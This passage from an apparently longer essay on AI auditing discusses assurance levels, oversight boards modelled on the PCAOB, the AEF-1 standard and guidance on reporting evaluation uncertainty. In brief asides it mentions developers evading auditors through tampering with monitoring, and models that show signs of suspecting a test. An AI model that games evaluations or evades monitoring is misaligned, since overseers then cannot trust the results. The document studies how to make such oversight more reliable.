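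| 2. Moderate | At least months, with internal documents, staff interviews and partial access to the model's workings | The company's own tests gave the same results when auditors repeated them, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring equipment |
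| 4. Very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it has tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Each level rules out more possible errors. At level 1, the auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust, so they can vouch only for the system they tested, and only for a short time. At level 2, they check the company's account against direct evidence and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. Even level 3 would not satisfy someone who thinks the company would exploit any chance to deceive its auditors.

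Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels infeasible but thought heavy investment might make them feasible during 2027.

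The hypothetical firm that called a model "safe" had tested it for three days, which is too short even for level 1 of the scheme. At most, the firm could have reported that its 200 attempts had failed. A tribunal could therefore have treated "safe" as an overstatement, much as reviewers did with the FBI's hair testimony.

But Brundage and colleagues describe a level 3 conclusion as "highly likely to be true" and attach no percentage to any level, so readers could disagree about the odds as widely as Sherman Kent's colleagues did. A professional body could fix this by setting percentages and checking them against later audits. For example, it could expect nine in ten level 1 conclusions to hold up in a later level 2 audit, then count how many did. It would get results within a year or two, without waiting for a catastrophe.

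All the example conclusions in the plan are reassuring. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors could also be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor, but they expect companies to fix many problems before the report comes out. Those fixes are good for safety, but readers who see mostly clean reports may underestimate how often auditors find problems. Auditors could also use the same levels to restrain overconfident claims of danger. One working attack proves that a safeguard can fail, even if the auditors had only a weekend to find it, but showing that a catastrophe is likely takes much more evidence.

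### An auditor of auditors

Individual auditors would earn certifications in tiers. The first tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialists could add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity. Firms could gain accreditation based on their certified staff and quality controls. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to set standards with government approval, inspect audits, fine auditors and revoke credentials. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets.

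Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts while earning about $25 million a year from the audit and $27 million from other work for the company. At the time, accounting firms largely policed one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy.

PCAOB inspectors check for something very close to overconfidence when they read auditors' working papers and decide whether the auditors had gathered enough evidence to support the opinion they signed. An audit can be deficient even if the company's accounts turn out to be accurate. The PCAOB reports that the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency rose from 34% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. At the four largest US firms it was 20% in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they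 look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

These rates are high for a profession with detailed standards, licences and more than 20 years of inspections, and AI auditors would probably do worse at first. But inspections seem to help. The accounting researchers Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2017 that when inspectors criticised more of a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm became more willing to report weak controls at clients whose accounts contained errors.

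Few deficient audits lead to a penalty. The PCAOB inspects hundreds of audits a year but usually completes only a few dozen disciplinary cases. These typically end in a censure, a fine or a ban that the accountant can later ask to have lifted. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, its largest fine until then, because staff had shared answers to training exams and misled investigators. As in the case of the toxicologist Cassandra Cavazos in Texas, dishonesty about training was easier to punish than a weakly supported conclusion. The PCAOB's disciplinary hearings are normally private, and it doesn't publish its criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

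A similar board for AI would have less freedom than a private society to punish public statements. Congress set up the PCAOB as a private nonprofit, but in 2010 the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government for constitutional purposes. An AI board with compulsory powers would therefore probably have to respect the First Amendment.

### Signed findings

Brundage and colleagues mention signatures only in a footnote. They worry that a lead auditor might act as a front for a subcontractor with a conflict of interest, and they cite evidence that making lead auditors sign has improved financial audits.

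The evidence from auditing is mixed. Britain has required the partner in charge of an audit to sign in their own name since 2009. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li reported in 2013 that after the rule took effect, companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings, auditors qualified their opinions more often and audit fees rose. The United States has required firms to name the partner in a public filing since 2017, but Li and three other researchers found no clear improvement in audit quality. Both findings could be right, because being named in a filing is a weaker commitment than signing.

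Signing an audit takes little effort, and the Illinois audit law already requires it. A signature should discourage carelessness, because the signer has a reputation to lose. But an auditor who sincerely believes that a model is safe will sign willingly, even if that belief is overconfident.

### AEF-1 and the older codes

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1 without waiting for a board. Brundage and colleagues call it the first standard for frontier AI evaluation. Under AEF-1, an evaluator's pay may not depend on the results, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. The evaluator must also be free to choose its methods and criteria for success. Reports should identify the evaluator, the scope of the work, and any limits on access or publication.

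SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it. It asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters, and it discloses which versions it received and whether anyone paid for the work. If it had too little access to judge a risk, it says so in its public report. Developers can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not to hide unfavourable results. SecureBio tells readers whether the removals materially affect its conclusions.

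SecureBio describes no penalty for an evaluator that breaks AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues suggest that philanthropists, insurers and others pay watchdogs to check whether assessments meet the standard, which would at least expose a breach. The standard would help readers notice overconfidence because they could see what the evaluator had tested, but the invented firm could still describe its 200 attempts accurately and then write "safe".

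ACM's ethics code, last revised in 2018, applies more directly. It directs computing professionals to give "objective, credible evaluations", disclose a system's limitations, and take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. A member who overstated a model's safety could therefore break the code without lying. But ACM's best-known recent penalties, which included bans from its conferences and publications, followed an investigation into manipulated peer review.

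The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors also has a code for its members, but membership is voluntary, and none of the US audit laws described earlier requires auditors to join. Neither association appears to have publicly disciplined anyone for overstating AI risk or safety.

### Reporting uncertainty

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, published guidance on how precisely evaluators should report their results. *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who use automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. The network's ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union.

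The guidance tells evaluators to report each result with a measure of its uncertainty, such as a confidence interval. They should keep full records and run each question several times, because a model may answer differently on each attempt. If the model shows signs of suspecting a test, they should report this and discuss how it might affect the results, which is close to what cheema wanted from Anthropic.

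The network also warns evaluators not to adjust their prompts using the questions that produce the final score, because this may inflate the score. It suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test as a starting point. If an evaluator uses all 100 questions in a test for both purposes and the model answers 80 correctly, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 87%. If the evaluator reserves 25 questions and the model answers 20 of those correctly, the score is still 80%, but the interval runs from about 61% to 91%. The second result is more trustworthy but less precise, and reporting only the score would hide the difference.

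A confidence interval around a model's 80% score on a biology test shows how precise the score is, but not whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The network's guidance excludes the interpretation of results, tests of safeguards, and experiments such as Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The invented audit was a test of safeguards, so the guidance would not apply to it.

Member institutes have published advice on some of these gaps. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to state explicitly which contexts their results apply to (ISED, *What information should AI evaluators share?*). The French institute recommends deciding at the start which results would change the next step (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). Evaluators who wrote that down before testing would find it harder to treat whatever they found as reassuring.

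### Which proposals address confidence

Most of these measures deal with who evaluators are and who pays them, and only some limit how firmly they may state a conclusion.

| Measure | Independence | Confidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance levels | Stricter rules at higher levels | Yes, by linking each conclusion to the access behind it | None without a board |
| Oversight board | Yes | Yes, if inspectors check the evidence for each opinion | Fine or loss of credentials |
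| Signed findings | Partly, by exposing a front | Only indirectly | Depends on the board or law |
| AEF-1 | Yes | Only through disclosure | SecureBio describes none |
| ACM's code | Partly | Yes, in general terms | Up to expulsion |
| Government network's guidance | No | Yes for test scores, no for what they mean | None |

The distinction matters because an evaluator can be completely independent and still be overconfident, like the invented firm, which had no stake in the developer. Independence rules are still worth having because they remove one important reason for exaggerating. They are also easier to write and enforce than rules against overconfidence, since a tribunal can check a bank record more easily than a judgement.

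### Few auditors, and who pays them

A profession needs enough members to judge one another fairly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier developers. It cites research that found close social ties between the two groups and similar ways of thinking about AI risk. If two auditors learned the subject in the same circles, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

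Demand for auditors may grow faster than supply, since a White House body has told frontier developers to hire some by the end of December 2026. Brundage and colleagues would train academics, who already have many of the skills, and let recent employees of a developer do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who owns no shares in that developer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators' proficiency, as forensic laboratories do. Such tests could also measure restraint if they included some cases with evidence too weak for any conclusion.

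Auditors also depend on the companies they audit for income. Banning fees tied to results does not solve this, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, because an auditor may still want to be rehired. They wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund to which frontier developers would contribute. This would weaken the financial link between an auditor and its client, although the fund would be started by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association.

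Money is probably an easier problem than access, because developers decide who sees their models. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who probe a model risk losing access or receiving legal threats. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies and give them access similar to employees'. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings already threaten the evaluators' independence.

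Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitrator with binding powers settle disputes over access, and that evaluators be able to report "insufficient evidence", so that a company would gain nothing by withholding information. Brundage and colleagues would go further and let auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. That might be fair to a company with something to hide, but it could produce false alarms about one that is only protecting trade secrets.

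Evaluators could also publish their disagreements with a developer's risk rating. METR published both its original review of Anthropic's February report and the version it updated after Anthropic responded, with an appendix on the differences. SecureBio publishes its own report beside the developer's when disclosure is appropriate. This directly discourages overconfidence, because a developer that rates a risk "very low" knows a reviewer may publicly reply that its evidence doesn't show that. Evaluators could do this without a tribunal, as long as their contracts let them publish.

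### Liability, capture and measurement

A developer whose share price falls could sue an auditor for calling its model dangerous, and victims could sue an auditor for calling a model safe. AI auditors usually have much less money than developers, so they may refuse to examine the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices, but only if either the auditor or the developer remains liable for harm. This protection is narrower than the near-immunity in the FRONTIER Act, and it would give auditors more reason to follow the board's standards because they would lose it if they ignored them. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, asks for specialised insurance. Insurers could charge careless auditors more, but they would have few past claims on which to base their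 prices.

An oversight board can also fall under the influence of the firms it oversees. KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and used leaked lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine to revise its files before the inspections. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $50 million in 2019. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues want the board to have significant representation from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments to help appoint its members. Politicians can also weaken a board. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled against that provision.

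Kalkar and colleagues fear a less obvious form of capture, in which developers' interests determine which questions evaluators ask. They point to a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They want evaluators to examine everyday uses of AI too, such as screening job applicants. Several of them stand to benefit, because they work for evaluation organisations that would gain customers. But their proposal would help with calibration, because everyday harms are common enough for a professional body to check evaluators' predictions against results.

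The most serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to measure much of what auditors would certify. Brown told Fathom that AI assurance is "still the Wild West", with no firm standard for sufficient testing. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of Kalkar's who runs an evaluation company, said she always has to work out with the client what a good result would be. A board would find it hard to punish an auditor for missing a standard that the auditor and client had set themselves.

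Brundage and colleagues argue that a board should set the goals of an audit and let the methods change as the science improves. The board could start with faults inspectors can already recognise, such as a conclusion about a model the auditor never tested. Like the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act, it could also have a second team repeat an audit, ideally with the same access as the first. If one team calls the risk "very low" and the other "high", at least one has probably misjudged the evidence, and the board can investigate without waiting for harm.

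Letting auditors report "insufficient evidence" would also help, as long as they could still volunteer a probability, which fingerprint examiners could not do under their old rule. A board should keep those probabilities so it can check each auditor's track record later.
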